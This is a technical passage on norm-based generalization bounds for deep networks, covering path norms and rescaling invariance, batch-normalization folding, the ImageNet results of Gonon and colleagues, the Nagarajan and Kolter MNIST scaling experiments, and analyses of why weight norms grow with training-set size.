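Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. We can therefore multiply all the weights leading into a unit by c and divide all the weights leading out of it by c without changing the network's function. Every path through the unit gains one factor of c and one factor of 1/c, so the path products don't change either.

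The table shows what happens when we do this to the first hidden unit of the small network.

| c | Product of spectral norms | Product of Frobenius norms | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.71 | 7.07 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 447 | 447 | 9 | 5 |

All three rows describe the same function, so they have the same test error on any data. For this function, a bound that contains one of the layer products can be arbitrarily large, while a bound that contains a path norm has a single value.

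If we multiply the whole first layer by 10 and divide the whole second layer by 10, the factors cancel in the products as well. The products grow only when the rescaling differs from unit to unit.

### What the path norm does not cancel

Multiplying the output weights by 10 raises φ₁ from 9 to 90 and φ₂ from 5 to 50 without changing any predicted label, so the path norm, like the other norms, has to be measured relative to the margin.

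Small increases in the weights compound in the path norm, as they do in the products of layer norms. If all the weights of an 18-layer network grow by 10%, the path norm grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁸, or about 5.6. But in a ReLU network without biases, the outputs and margins grow by the same factor, so the path norm divided by the margin γ does not change. Uniform growth of the weights therefore cannot explain a rise in this ratio, and some paths must have grown relative to the network's margins. Dividing by the margin does not settle how the measure changes with n, though. Zhang and Louis found that the path norm's learning curve depends on the optimizer and learning rate.

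The path norm also does not account for cancellation between paths. For example, two hidden units that have the same incoming weights, and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, cancel each other in the output, but their paths still increase the norm.

### From the path norm to a generalization bound

For a given input, some hidden units are active and the others output zero. Each path whose hidden units are all active contributes its path product times the input coordinate where the path starts, and the network's output is the sum of these contributions. The path products therefore determine how steeply the output can change. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, the output of a single-output network changes by at most φ₁ · ε.

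By this inequality, moving each input of the small network by at most 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.9. The largest change that can occur is 0.6, when only the second hidden unit is active. The bound is larger because φ₁ adds up the absolute values of all four paths, even though the two units' effects partly cancel when both are active.

Like a limit on the product of spectral norms, this inequality does not give a useful generalization bound by itself. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro used the structure of the network to prove a better one. Let D be the input dimension and B∞ the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. For ReLU networks with one output, at most L layers and ℓ1 path norm at most φ₁,

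Rademacher complexity ≤ 2^L · √(2 ln(2D)) · B∞ · φ₁ / √n.

The width does not appear, and the units need not form layers. Any arrangement without loops will do.

The theorem covers only the ℓ1 path norm, because copying hidden units can shrink the ℓ2 path norm without changing the function. If we replace each unit in a hidden layer with 100 copies that have the same incoming weights, and divide the outgoing weights by 100, the function stays the same, but each path becomes 100 paths with a hundredth of the original product. Their absolute values add up to the original value, so φ₁ does not change. Their squares add up to 100 × (1/100)² = 1/100 of the original square, so φ₂ falls tenfold. With enough copies, we can make φ₂ as small as we like. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved that in networks with more than two layers, no path norm with a power above 1 guarantees generalization unless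 the width is also limited.

They also pointed out that φ₁ still doesn't capture the benefit of reusing features, which is one of the usual arguments for deep networks. A tree-shaped network, in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit, can compute any function with the smallest possible path norm, so reusing features never lowers that minimum.

### The extension to modern networks

The factor 2^L is 262,144 for 18 layers. Gonon and colleagues removed it and extended the theorem to networks with several outputs, biases, skip connections and pooling. For a network with k outputs whose max-pooling units each compare at most K values, and inputs with B∞ of at least 1, their result implies

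expected generalization gap ≤ 4 · λ · C · B∞ · φ₁ / √n, where C = √(L ln(5K) + ln(2.5 · (D + 1) · k)).

φ₁ is again a limit fixed in advance, and λ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the outputs, which is √2 for cross-entropy. For the error rate, the gap is measured with the margin loss, and λ is 2/γ. The max-pooling units must have no biases. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, C is about 9.4.

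The proof combines rescaling with the exponential argument that Golowich and colleagues used for products of layer norms. Bounding φ₁ does not bound any single weight, because rescaling can make individual weights arbitrarily large. Gonon and colleagues therefore rescale the network so that the absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias add up to 1. This changes neither the function nor φ₁. They then remove the units step by step, treating ReLU, pooling and linear units as separate groups.

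*Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* (Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues, 2019) had also avoided the exponential factor, using an earlier idea by Barron and Klusowski. Dividing the absolute path products by their sum, φ₁, gives a probability distribution over paths. In the small network, the four paths get probabilities of 2/9, 1/9, 2/9 and 4/9. The method draws M paths at random from this distribution and uses the counts to build a simpler network with at most LM nonzero weights. The approximation error shrinks as φ₁/√M, times a factor that depends on depth and effective width. A network with a small path norm is therefore close to one of a fairly short list of sparse networks, and the length of that list limits the capacity of such networks.

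Theisen and colleagues describe their measure as the norm of a product of matrices instead of a product of norms. For the small network, multiplying the absolute output weights (1, 2) by the first-layer matrix gives (4, 5), whose entries add up to 9.

### Why the path norm is never larger than the matching product

To compare the path norm with a product of layer norms, we need a layer norm that treats the weights in the same way. For φ₁, this is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit of the layer. If the network has one output, φ₁ is at most the product of these norms across the layers.

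This follows from the forward pass, where all inputs are 1, so no unit in the first layer can exceed that layer's largest sum. No unit in the second layer can exceed that sum times the second layer's largest sum, and so on up to the output. With several outputs, the same argument applies to each.

In the small network, the absolute values of the weights into each hidden unit add up to 3, as do those into the output unit. Multiplying the largest sums from each layer gives 9, the same as φ₁. Rescaling the first hidden unit with c = 10 raises the largest sum in the first layer to 30 and lowers the sum at the output to 2.1. The product rises to 63, while φ₁ stays at 9. The two are always equal in networks rescaled as in the proof by Gonon and colleagues, so the path norm is the smallest value that rescaling can give the product.

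The product of the layer norms can exceed the path norm by any amount. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of M and an outgoing weight of 0, and another has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of M. The network always outputs zero and its path norm is zero, but the product of its layer norms is M². Gonon and colleagues also cite large comparisons in which the path norm correlated positively with the generalization gap, while products of layer norms correlated negatively with it.

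The ranking depends on matching each path norm with the right layer norm. For φ₂, the matching layer norm is the length of the longest row of weights. No row is longer than the spectral norm, so with one output φ₂ is never larger than the product of spectral norms. This helps little with a bound, because neither quantity guarantees generalization at unlimited width. φ₁, however, can be far larger than the product of spectral norms. In the random matrix with entries of ±1/√h that Vardi and colleagues use, the absolute weights into each unit add up to √h. When several such layers are stacked, each multiplies φ₁ by √h, while its spectral norm stays below a small constant.

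### Normalization layers

Most image networks, including ResNets, use batch normalization, which complicates the definition of their weights. During training, a batch normalization layer takes a unit's input y, subtracts its mean μ over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation s over the same batch. It then multiplies by a trained scale g and adds a trained shift d.

If we multiply the unit's incoming weights by 10, y, μ and s all become ten times as large, so the normalized output stays the same. *Norm matters* (2018) expresses this in a formula where the layer's output depends only on the direction of the incoming weight vector, not its length. But if a path norm skips the normalization layer, the product of weights along every path through the unit still grows tenfold. Unlike when ReLU units are rescaled, no other weights are divided to compensate.

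The solution is to compute the norm after training, when μ and s are fixed. The normalization is then a multiplication and an addition, and one can fold it into the preceding layer, as *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) describes for speeding up trained networks:

new weights = (g/s) · old weights, new bias = (g/s) · (old bias − μ) + d.

Multiplying the old weights by 10 also multiplies s by 10, so the new weights stay the same, except for the small effect of a constant that implementations add to the variance. Gonon and colleagues likewise treat batch normalization as an ordinary layer with fixed weights.

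Folding makes the path norm depend on the training data in a second way, through μ and s. A unit whose input barely varies across the training images has a small s, and so large folded weights. The computation gives a meaningless result if a program leaves batch normalization in training mode during the forward pass with absolute weights, because the layers then normalize the sums again.

Neyshabur's thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), interprets batch normalization as a change of variables within the same class of networks, which mainly alters the path training takes. The earlier *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) defines a family of measures that includes both batch normalization and Path-SGD, an optimizer unaffected by rescaling, as special cases.

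Layer normalization, which is common in language models, computes its mean and standard deviation separately for every input, so fixed weights cannot replace it. Gonon and colleagues' definition also excludes attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions. Their path norm therefore does not apply to standard transformers.

### The bound on ImageNet

Gonon and colleagues evaluated their bound on five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, using trained weights from the PyTorch library. They set n to 1,268,355, which is 99% of the ImageNet training images. The largest normalized pixel value, B∞, was about 2.6. The factor multiplying λφ₁ was then 0.088 for ResNet18 and 0.23 for ResNet152, so the bound would be informative for ResNet18 if φ₁ were below about 10.

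The value of φ₁ was 1.3 × 10³⁰. With λ = √2, the bound on the cross-entropy gap is about 1.6 × 10²⁹, while the training loss of such networks is typically between 1 and 2. If the norm stayed fixed, lowering the bound to that level would take roughly 10⁵⁸ times as many images. For the four deeper networks, φ₁ was too large to store in the 32-bit format.

The margins cannot make up for this, because the largest training margins were around 30, and for any γ above that, every training example counts as an error and the bound exceeds 1.

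Spread evenly over 18 layers, a value like 10³⁰ is a factor of about 47 per layer, similar to what a random matrix with a few thousand columns would contribute. Gonon and colleagues list several reasons why the bound overstates the capacity of such networks. It assumes that an input can activate every path at once, counts all nine inputs of a max-pooling unit although only one gets through, and does not account for a convolutional layer applying the same weights at many positions.

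The ℓ2 path norms were far smaller, at about 250 for ResNet18 and 110 for ResNet34. They rose to 2 × 10⁸ for ResNet50 and 9 × 10¹⁰ for ResNet152, but this is weak evidence about the effect of depth alone, because the three deepest networks used weights from a newer PyTorch release than the other two and have differently structured blocks. The theorem also does not cover φ₂, and copying units shows that a small φ₂ can simply reflect large width.

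Gonon and colleagues next tested whether accurate networks need such large path norms. They trained a ResNet18, removed the smallest 20% of the weights in each convolutional layer and 10% in the final layer, reset the remaining weights to their values after the fifth epoch (one pass through the training data), and trained again. After 19 rounds of pruning, about 1.4% of the convolutional weights remained and φ₁ had fallen from around 10³⁰ to around 10¹⁷. For the first 11 rounds, test accuracy was higher than that of the unpruned network. In this single run, the original path norm was therefore many orders of magnitude larger than accuracy required. The bound after the last round was still about 10¹⁶.

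They also varied the training set size n, from about 634,000 images down to about 40,000, with three random seeds for each size. They saw no clear trend in φ₁ with n; it seemed to change mildly with the number of epochs instead. If φ₁ does not change with n, the bound has only the uninformative slope of −1/2. All runs lasted 90 epochs, so networks trained on fewer images also took fewer training steps, and the experiment did not separate the effect of training set size from that of the number of steps.

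### Path-norm bounds from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly used path norms in smaller networks or combined them with other methods. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) derives matching upper and lower bounds for multilayer networks trained with a penalty on a mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 path norms. Its results hold for any Lipschitz activation, although the rescaling argument for path norms applies only to activations like the ReLU. *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) studies one-hidden-layer networks whose units raise the ReLU output to a power s. It bounds their test error when the true function is smooth and training minimizes the squared error plus a multiple of φ₁. Both penalties control the path norm directly, whereas the ImageNet networks were trained without one.

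Rescaling a network's units can make the divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) instead measures the divergence between distributions of path products and weight signs. This divergence does not depend on rescaling and is never larger than the original.

The most encouraging numbers come from Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*. They combine the path norm with distance from initialization. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, their measure is

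κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁽⁰⁾‖,

where wⱼ holds the weights into hidden unit j, wⱼ⁽⁰⁾ their initial values, and vⱼ the unit's output weight. The bound is proportional to κ/√n for inputs of length 1, plus a term for the outputs of the untrained hidden units, and it depends on width only through logarithms. κ is never larger than the distance of the hidden layer from initialization times the length of the output weight vector, both measured by the Frobenius norm. It can be smaller by a factor of √h. This happens, for example, when all output weights have the same size and training moves only one of the h hidden units.

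κ loses some invariance when we measure it from the initial weights. If we rescale a trained unit without also rescaling its starting weights, the function stays the same but κ changes.

Lei and Xie trained networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, and with up to 131,072 units to distinguish airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 at every width, although the largest network had more than 200 million weights and was trained on only 13,007 images. None of the earlier bounds they computed, including one with the standard path norm, stayed below 1 at every width. But these were two-class problems, and training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1 or after a set number of epochs, so the networks did not have to fit every example. Each task also had only one training set size, so the experiments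 don't show how κ grows with n.

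## Bounds that rise with the training set: the MNIST measurements

Measuring how a norm grows with the training set size n requires training the same architecture on training sets of different sizes. Neyshabur and colleagues did this in 2017 by training their VGG network on subsets of CIFAR-10. Their plots contained the first signs of a problem with using norms to measure generalization, although many readers took the plots as support for doing so.

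### What the 2017 plots showed

Neyshabur and colleagues expected a good capacity measure to grow almost in proportion to n when the labels are random, because the network has to memorize the label of every extra example. With true labels, they expected it to grow only a little, because the regularities that fit the old examples also fit most of the new ones.

A bound proportional to √(capacity/n) would then stay nearly flat for random labels, as the test error does, and fall for true labels.

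The plots showed the product of Frobenius norms, the product of spectral norms and the two path norms, all squared and divided by the squared margin. Every network had zero training error. The gap in these measures between random and true labels widened as n increased, most clearly for the Frobenius norms and the ℓ2 path norm.

But the norms of the networks trained on true labels also rose, as Nagarajan and Kolter later pointed out. In 2017 this didn't look like a failure, since Neyshabur and colleagues had expected some growth. They plotted the measures without dividing by n and reported no slopes, so the plots didn't show whether the norms grew slowly enough for a bound to fall.

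In another experiment, networks trained on 10,000 correctly labelled images had higher test error and higher norms as more randomly labelled images were added to the training set. This also seems to support norms as a measure of generalization, but adding images makes the training set larger, which can raise the norms by itself.

Nagarajan and Kolter published the first slopes in the workshop paper where they argued for measuring distance from initialization. For networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance typically grew between n^0.25 and n^0.4 when the labels were correct. It grew faster in narrow networks and with noisy labels. The experiments in the paper's appendix used squared-error loss and a batch size of 64.

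These exponents are below 1/2, so a bound proportional to the distance divided by √n would still fall, although slowly. But the bounds for deep networks also contain the product of spectral norms. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this product is at most c^L · (1 + distance)^L for L layers, where c is constant apart from logarithmic factors. If the distance grows as n^0.4 in a five-layer network, the product could grow as fast as n². This is only an upper limit, so the actual rate has to be measured.

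### The main experiment

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter measured how these bounds change with training set size. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, using cross-entropy loss and SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. They stopped training when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which means the network gave the correct class at least e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the probability of any other class.

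The stopping rule makes the norms of networks trained on different amounts of data comparable. It also determines the margin threshold γ. With γ = 10, at most 1% of the training examples fall below the threshold, so the first term of the margin bound is at most 0.01 and the bound depends almost entirely on the norm term.

The training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 images, a factor of 256. The table gives each measured exponent and the change it implies over this range.

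| Quantity | Exponent of n | Change with 256 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | −0.43 | falls about 11-fold |
| Distance from initialization | at least 0.4 | rises about 9-fold |
| Product of spectral norms | about 1 | rises about 256-fold |
| Bounds | at least 0.68 | rise about 43-fold |

The last row, which omits constants and logarithms, covers both the spectral complexity bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayes bound with the same product of spectral norms. Both use distances from the initial weights instead of from zero.

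In the Nagarajan and Kolter plot, the bounds range from around ten thousand to a few hundred thousand, so they are vacuous at every training set size. The more serious defect is that they rise with training set size while the test error falls. A better proof might reduce a bound by a constant factor, even a million, but the bound would still rise.

The bound based on parameter counting is roughly Lh/√n for a network with L layers of width h, again without constants and logarithms. For this architecture, it falls from about 450 to 28 over the same range. The norm-based bounds, which were meant to improve on parameter counting, are larger throughout, and the difference increases as the training set grows. Parameter counting is still not a good explanation of generalization, because its slope would be −0.5 for any dataset.

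In the capacity units of the 2017 plots, a bound that rises as n^0.68 corresponds to a capacity that grows as n^2.36, or nearly 500,000-fold over this range. Neyshabur and colleagues had expected capacity to grow in proportion to n for random labels, although the MNIST labels here were correct. To match the measured test error, capacity should have grown only as n^0.14, or little more than doubled.

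### How the exponents fit together

For a fixed architecture and a fixed margin, the PAC-Bayes bound is proportional to

(‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖) · √( Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ − Zᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖² ) / √n,

where Zᵢ holds the initial weights of layer i. Suppose that all five layers share the growth equally. The product of spectral norms grows as n, so each layer's spectral norm grows as n^0.2. Each layer's distance from initialization grows as n^0.4, so the ratio under the square root sign contributes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the exponent. Dividing by √n subtracts 0.5. The total is

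1 + (0.4 − 0.2) − 0.5 = 0.7,

close to the measured 0.68. Each layer's spectral norm only about triples when the training set becomes 256 times as large, but five triplings multiply to 243.

The equal split is only an illustration. When Nagarajan and Kolter plotted the layers separately, both the spectral norm and the distance from initialization depended most strongly on n in the lowest layer, which receives the image. An unequal split changes how much the ratio adds to the exponent, but the product still adds 1. Even if the ratio did not grow, the bound would rise as n^0.5.

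The product of the spectral norms is a poor measure of how strongly a network magnifies typical inputs. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) trained an 11-layer network on 4,096 MNIST images and compared the length of the signal after the tenth layer with the limit implied by the spectral norms. The limit was at least 100 times too high. The experiment used a single training set size, so it doesn't show whether the limit becomes looser with more data.

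Nagarajan and Kolter also considered measuring distance from a point other than the initialization. If SGD always ended in the same small region far from its starting point, the centre of that region would be a better reference. They trained networks from the same initial weights on two independently drawn training sets and measured the distance between the resulting weights. This distance grew with n much as the distance from initialization did. Any ball that contains both solutions must be at least that wide, so a better centre could reduce the distance term but would not stop it from growing with n.

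Even when two networks were trained on the same data in a different order, the distance between their weights grew with training set size as fast as the distance from initialization. But all networks on the straight line between the weights learned from two independent training sets had the same test error as the two endpoints. The bounds therefore depend on movements in weight space that hardly matter for classifying new images.

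### How much depends on the setup

Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the measurements with other margins, widths, depths and batch sizes. The table lists the exponents they reported. The last column gives the factor each exponent implies for the same 256-fold increase in n.

| Setting | Exponent of the bounds | Exponent of the test error | Change in the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | at least 0.68 | −0.43 | rise 43-fold |
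| Main experiment, γ set to the median margin | at least 0.48 | −0.43 | rise 14-fold |
| Width 128 | at least 0.94 | not reported | rise 180-fold |
| Width 2,000 | at least 0.79 | not reported | rise 80-fold |
| Batch size 32 | −0.23 | −0.44 | fall to 28% |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.066 at best | −0.35 | fall to 69% |

A larger γ shrinks the bound, but growing margins only partly offset the growing norms. The median training margin grew as n^0.2, so setting γ to the median reduces the exponent from 0.68 to 0.48. This choice also raises the first term of the bound to 0.5, before the norm term is added, because half of the training examples have margins below the median.

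Changing the batch size had the largest effect. With 32 images per update instead of one, the bounds fell as n increased, while the exponent of the test error hardly changed. Spectral-norm bounds therefore do not always rise with more data. But they did not track the learning curve at either batch size, because they rose at 1 and fell too slowly at 32. A batch size of 1 is also unusual, since the other experiments described here that report a batch size used between 16 and 256.

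The bounds also ranked batch sizes incorrectly. With a fixed training set of 16,384 images, they fell by about two orders of magnitude as the batch size increased, while the test error rose slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches push the weights farther from their initial values because their updates are noisier.

Shallower networks behaved better, as one would expect if growth compounds across layers. For the network with one hidden layer, Nagarajan and Kolter included a third bound, which Neyshabur, Li and colleagues had derived specifically for two-layer networks. Without logarithms, it is

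‖W₂‖_F · (‖W₁ − Z₁‖_F + ‖Z₁‖) / (γ√n) + √(h/n).

This bound measures the hidden layer by its distance from initialization and the spectral norm of its initial weights, so it avoids the full product of trained spectral norms. Nagarajan and Kolter plotted only the first term, which was almost constant, like the other two bounds. The second term falls as n^(−1/2) whatever the network has learned. With 50,000 hidden units, it stays above 1 until there are 50,000 training examples, nearly the whole MNIST training set.

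With cross-entropy, rising norms might only reflect the stopping rule, so they also tried squared error, which can reach its minimum at a finite distance from the starting point. They trained until the average loss was 0.05. The distance from initialization still grew at least as n^0.35, and the product of spectral norms grew at least as n^0.315 from 2,048 examples upwards. The squared error on test data fell as n^(−0.38). Rising norms are therefore not specific to cross-entropy, although the product grew much more slowly than in the main experiment. They did not report an exponent for the bounds with squared error. If the product's growth were split equally across five layers and the margins stayed constant, the exponent would be about 0.315 + (0.35 − 0.063) − 0.5, or 0.10, so the bound would less than double over a 256-fold increase in n.

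Frobenius norms measured from zero also grow, but visibly only when n is much larger than the width. In a wide network, the large norm of the initial weights hides the effect of training until the weights have moved a comparable distance. Nagarajan and Kolter used a narrower network, with 256 units per layer, to make the growth easier to see. Its total distance from zero grew at least as fast as n^0.42 once the training set exceeded 8,192 images. They did not plot the bound of Golowich and colleagues, which multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms, but they did not expect it to behave much better because it contains nearly the same norms.

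Nagarajan and Kolter saw these results as a sign of a problem with uniform convergence itself, and then proved that it fails in certain constructed examples. The measurements alone show only that particular bounds scale badly for fully connected networks on MNIST, and that how badly they scale depends on the training settings.

### Later measurements

Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020) ran the closest replication in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*. They trained four-layer ReLU networks on 100 to 10,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with batch sizes of 16 and 128. They used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain SGD. The L2 norm of all the weights and the product of the spectral norms both grew with n in every setting, and the product grew much faster.

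On CIFAR-10, with 128 images per update, the product grew faster than n. A bound proportional to the product divided by √n would therefore have grown faster than √n, before division by the margin. This suggests that the bounds also rise on datasets other than MNIST and with batches of more than one image.

This comparison is less controlled than Nagarajan and Kolter's. Banerjee and colleagues trained until the loss converged, not to a common margin, and used more epochs for larger training sets. With batches of 128, their MNIST networks received about 100 updates when trained on 100 images and about 27,650 when trained on 10,000. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the largest set received about 118,500 updates. Some of the growth in the norms probably comes from this longer training. They also plotted the norms without dividing by the margins, and the margins may have grown too.

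Banerjee and colleagues proposed a bound without the product of spectral norms. Its main terms are the squared distance from the starting weights and a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, both divided by n. In their plots, the bound fell with n for several depths, widths and batch sizes. But their formula for the plots omits an extra margin that the theorem requires for ReLU networks. That margin increases with the length of the weight vector, which grew with n, so the plots do not establish that the complete bound falls.

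Valle-Pérez and Louis made the relation between error and training set size a formal test for generalization bounds. In their experiments, a different kind of PAC-Bayes bound roughly reproduced the slopes of learning curves on different datasets, so a bound for neural networks can have the right trend.

*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) tracks the norm throughout training instead of recording only its final value. It plots test error against the spectral complexity defined by Bartlett and colleagues, for several deep architectures and many training set sizes. Each curve has an optimal norm, where test error is lowest. A network trained on a fixed set of examples passes through a range of norms, so the measured growth with n depends on where along each curve training stops.

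## Why fitting more data makes the weights larger

A larger training set can raise the norm of a trained model in three ways. Each example that the model has to fit exactly adds a constraint that the weights must satisfy. More examples usually also mean more updates, and under cross-entropy the weights keep growing as long as training continues. The stopping rule also affects the margin, which determines how much of this growth remains when we divide the norm by it. The MNIST measurements mix all three effects, but we can separate them in simpler models.

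### Exact fitting in a linear model

Suppose each label equals w*·x plus random noise with variance σ², where w* is the vector of true weights and the input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. If the number of examples n is smaller than d, infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error finds the shortest of them if it starts from zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves this standard result.

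The shortest weight vector that fits the training data can never get shorter when an example is added. Any vector that fits n + 1 examples also fits the first n, so it is at least as long as the shortest vector that fits those n. This holds for any norm and any model.

We can find how fast the norm grows by following the steps Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) used to calculate the test error in *Two models of double descent for weak features*.

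1. Let the rows of the matrix X hold the inputs, and let ξ hold the noise in the n labels. The shortest exact solution is ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(Xw* + ξ).
2. This is a sum of two vectors, Pw* and Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ, where P projects onto the space that the training inputs span. The noise averages to zero whatever the inputs, so the expected squared lengths of the two vectors add up.
3. The inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace with no preferred direction. On average, the projection keeps a share n/d of the squared length of w*.
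4. The expected squared length of the noise vector is σ² times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. For Gaussian inputs, each of the n entries averages 1/(d − n − 1), provided that n is below d − 1.

The result is

expected ‖ŵ‖² = (n/d) · ‖w*‖² + σ² · n/(d − n − 1).

When n is much smaller than d, the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each has a length of about √d. To fit the noise in one label, the weights need a component of about σ/√d along that label's input. These n components are nearly perpendicular, so the noise part of the weights has a squared length of about nσ²/d.

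The linear bound multiplies the norm by the input length and divides by √n. With an input length of √d, this gives

√(‖w*‖² + σ² · d/(d − n − 1)).

When n is much smaller than d, this is close to √(‖w*‖² + σ²), which does not depend on n. The norm grows as √n, which cancels the division by √n. The table shows only the noise part, for d = 50,000 and σ² = 1.

| n | Noise part of the norm | Noise part of the bound |
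|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.101 | 1.005 |
| 5,000 | 0.333 | 1.054 |
| 25,000 | 1.000 | 1.414 |
| 45,000 | 3.000 | 3.163 |

Both columns rise steeply as n approaches d. Once n exceeds d, no weight vector can fit all the noisy labels, and the norm falls again. At n = 100,000, the noise part of the ordinary least-squares solution's norm is back to 1. The norm therefore grows here because the weights fit the noisy labels exactly, not simply because n increases.

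The norm also grows without noise, because a larger training set determines more of w*, so growth alone does not indicate memorization. With σ² = 0 and ‖w*‖ = 1, the norm rises from 0.1 at n = 500 to 0.71 at n = 25,000, while the squared test error falls from 0.99 to 0.5 and the bound stays at 1.

Still, this model is weak evidence against the bound, because with noise of variance 1 it learns almost nothing while n is far below d, so a flat bound is nearly right. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, studied a model that does learn. Its inputs have a few coordinates that determine the label and a very large number of "junk" coordinates, each with a tiny variance. The smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly learns the signal from the useful coordinates and uses the junk coordinates to fit the label noise. The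 junk coordinates of a new example are nearly perpendicular to those of the training examples, so fitting the noise hardly affects new predictions. As n grows, the test error approaches the lowest possible value, σ².

But the squared norm times the squared input length, divided by n, also approaches σ². The bound on the Rademacher complexity therefore stays near σ however many examples the model is trained on. Zhou and colleagues also proved that a more careful argument about the norm alone would not help, because the gap between training and test error grows without limit for some weight vectors that are at most as long as the trained one. They instead considered only the vectors in this set that fit the training data exactly, and *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extended this approach to more general Gaussian data.

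The discussion above is about the ordinary length of the weight vector. Zhang and Louis (2025) found in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* that other norms can grow at different rates on the same kind of data.

### Kernel methods with noisy labels

Growth can be much faster in a kernel method, a linear model on transformed inputs. With the popular Gaussian kernel, the transformed inputs have infinitely many dimensions, so an exact fit exists for any number of distinct examples. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, proved that if the labels are noisy, the norm exceeds

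A · exp(B · n^(1/d))

with high probability, where d is the input dimension and A and B are positive constants. This holds for every classifier that gets all the training labels right and has at least some fixed margin on a fixed share of them, whatever algorithm produced it.

The proof uses a generalization bound to derive a lower bound on the norm. The functions with norm at most R have a capacity of at most about (ln R)^d. If that capacity were small compared with the sample size n, the training loss and the expected loss would be close for all of these functions. But label noise keeps the expected loss above some fixed level, while the training loss is zero. The capacity must therefore grow at least in proportion to n, so ln R must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d).

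Most bounds for kernel methods multiply a power of the norm by a negative power of n, so they eventually go to infinity as n grows. With many input dimensions, however, this may happen only at very large n. For d = 50, n^(1/d) rises only from 1.13 at n = 500 to 1.19 at n = 5,000. The theorem does not give the constants, so experiments are needed to judge how much it matters in practice.

In one experiment, Belkin, Ma and Mandal generated two well-separated classes in 50 dimensions. Adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, but the classifiers remained about as accurate as the best possible one. The norm also rose quickly with the sample size n. On MNIST, 1% noise also raised the norm considerably. On TIMIT, a speech dataset whose labels are much harder to predict, even 10% extra noise hardly changed the norm. On both datasets, test error rose only about as much as it would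 for an ideal classifier with the same added noise.

The norm also grows with sample size when the labels are clean. Class labels jump from one value to another, and no function with a finite norm under a smooth kernel can jump, so the norm of the exact fit goes to infinity. The theorem does not give a rate for this growth. This noiseless case is closer to the MNIST measurements, because Nagarajan and Kolter added no label noise.

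### More updates

One pass through n examples in batches of b takes n/b updates, so if the number of epochs is fixed, the number of updates grows in proportion to n. Training to a margin target has a similar effect, because more examples have to reach the target before training stops.

With squared error, the updates vanish once the model fits its training data. With cross-entropy they only become smaller. An example with a large margin m pushes on the weights with a force of about e^(−m), which is never zero. If each update raises the margin by an amount proportional to e^(−m), the margin after t updates is roughly ln t. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear classifiers whose training examples a linear boundary can separate. For almost all such datasets, the weights after t updates are

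w(t) = v · ln t + a remainder that stays bounded,

where v is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

Logarithmic growth is slow. After 10,000 updates, a 256-fold increase in the number of updates makes the weights only about 1.6 times as large. In a network with L layers, the output depends on a product of L sets of weights, so each layer needs to grow even less. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) showed that the total norm then grows as (ln t)^(1/L). For five layers, the same increase in updates adds about 10%. Both results describe training after the model has fitted its data, and this late growth alone is too slow to explain the power laws on MNIST. But v also depends on the data. Each new example adds a constraint on v, so the exact-fitting argument applies to v too.

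Even slow growth in a norm can distort comparisons. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a fixed CIFAR-10 training set, the L2 norm they tracked rose from 13.6 at epoch 50 to 27.5 at epoch 4,000, while the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

The norm can grow faster while a model is still far from fitting its data. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) measured the norm of the language model T5-base at 104 checkpoints and found that it grew as √t, where t is the number of training steps. If a classifier trained for a fixed number of epochs behaved the same way, its norm would grow as √n, and a bound proportional to norm/√n would not fall as n increased.

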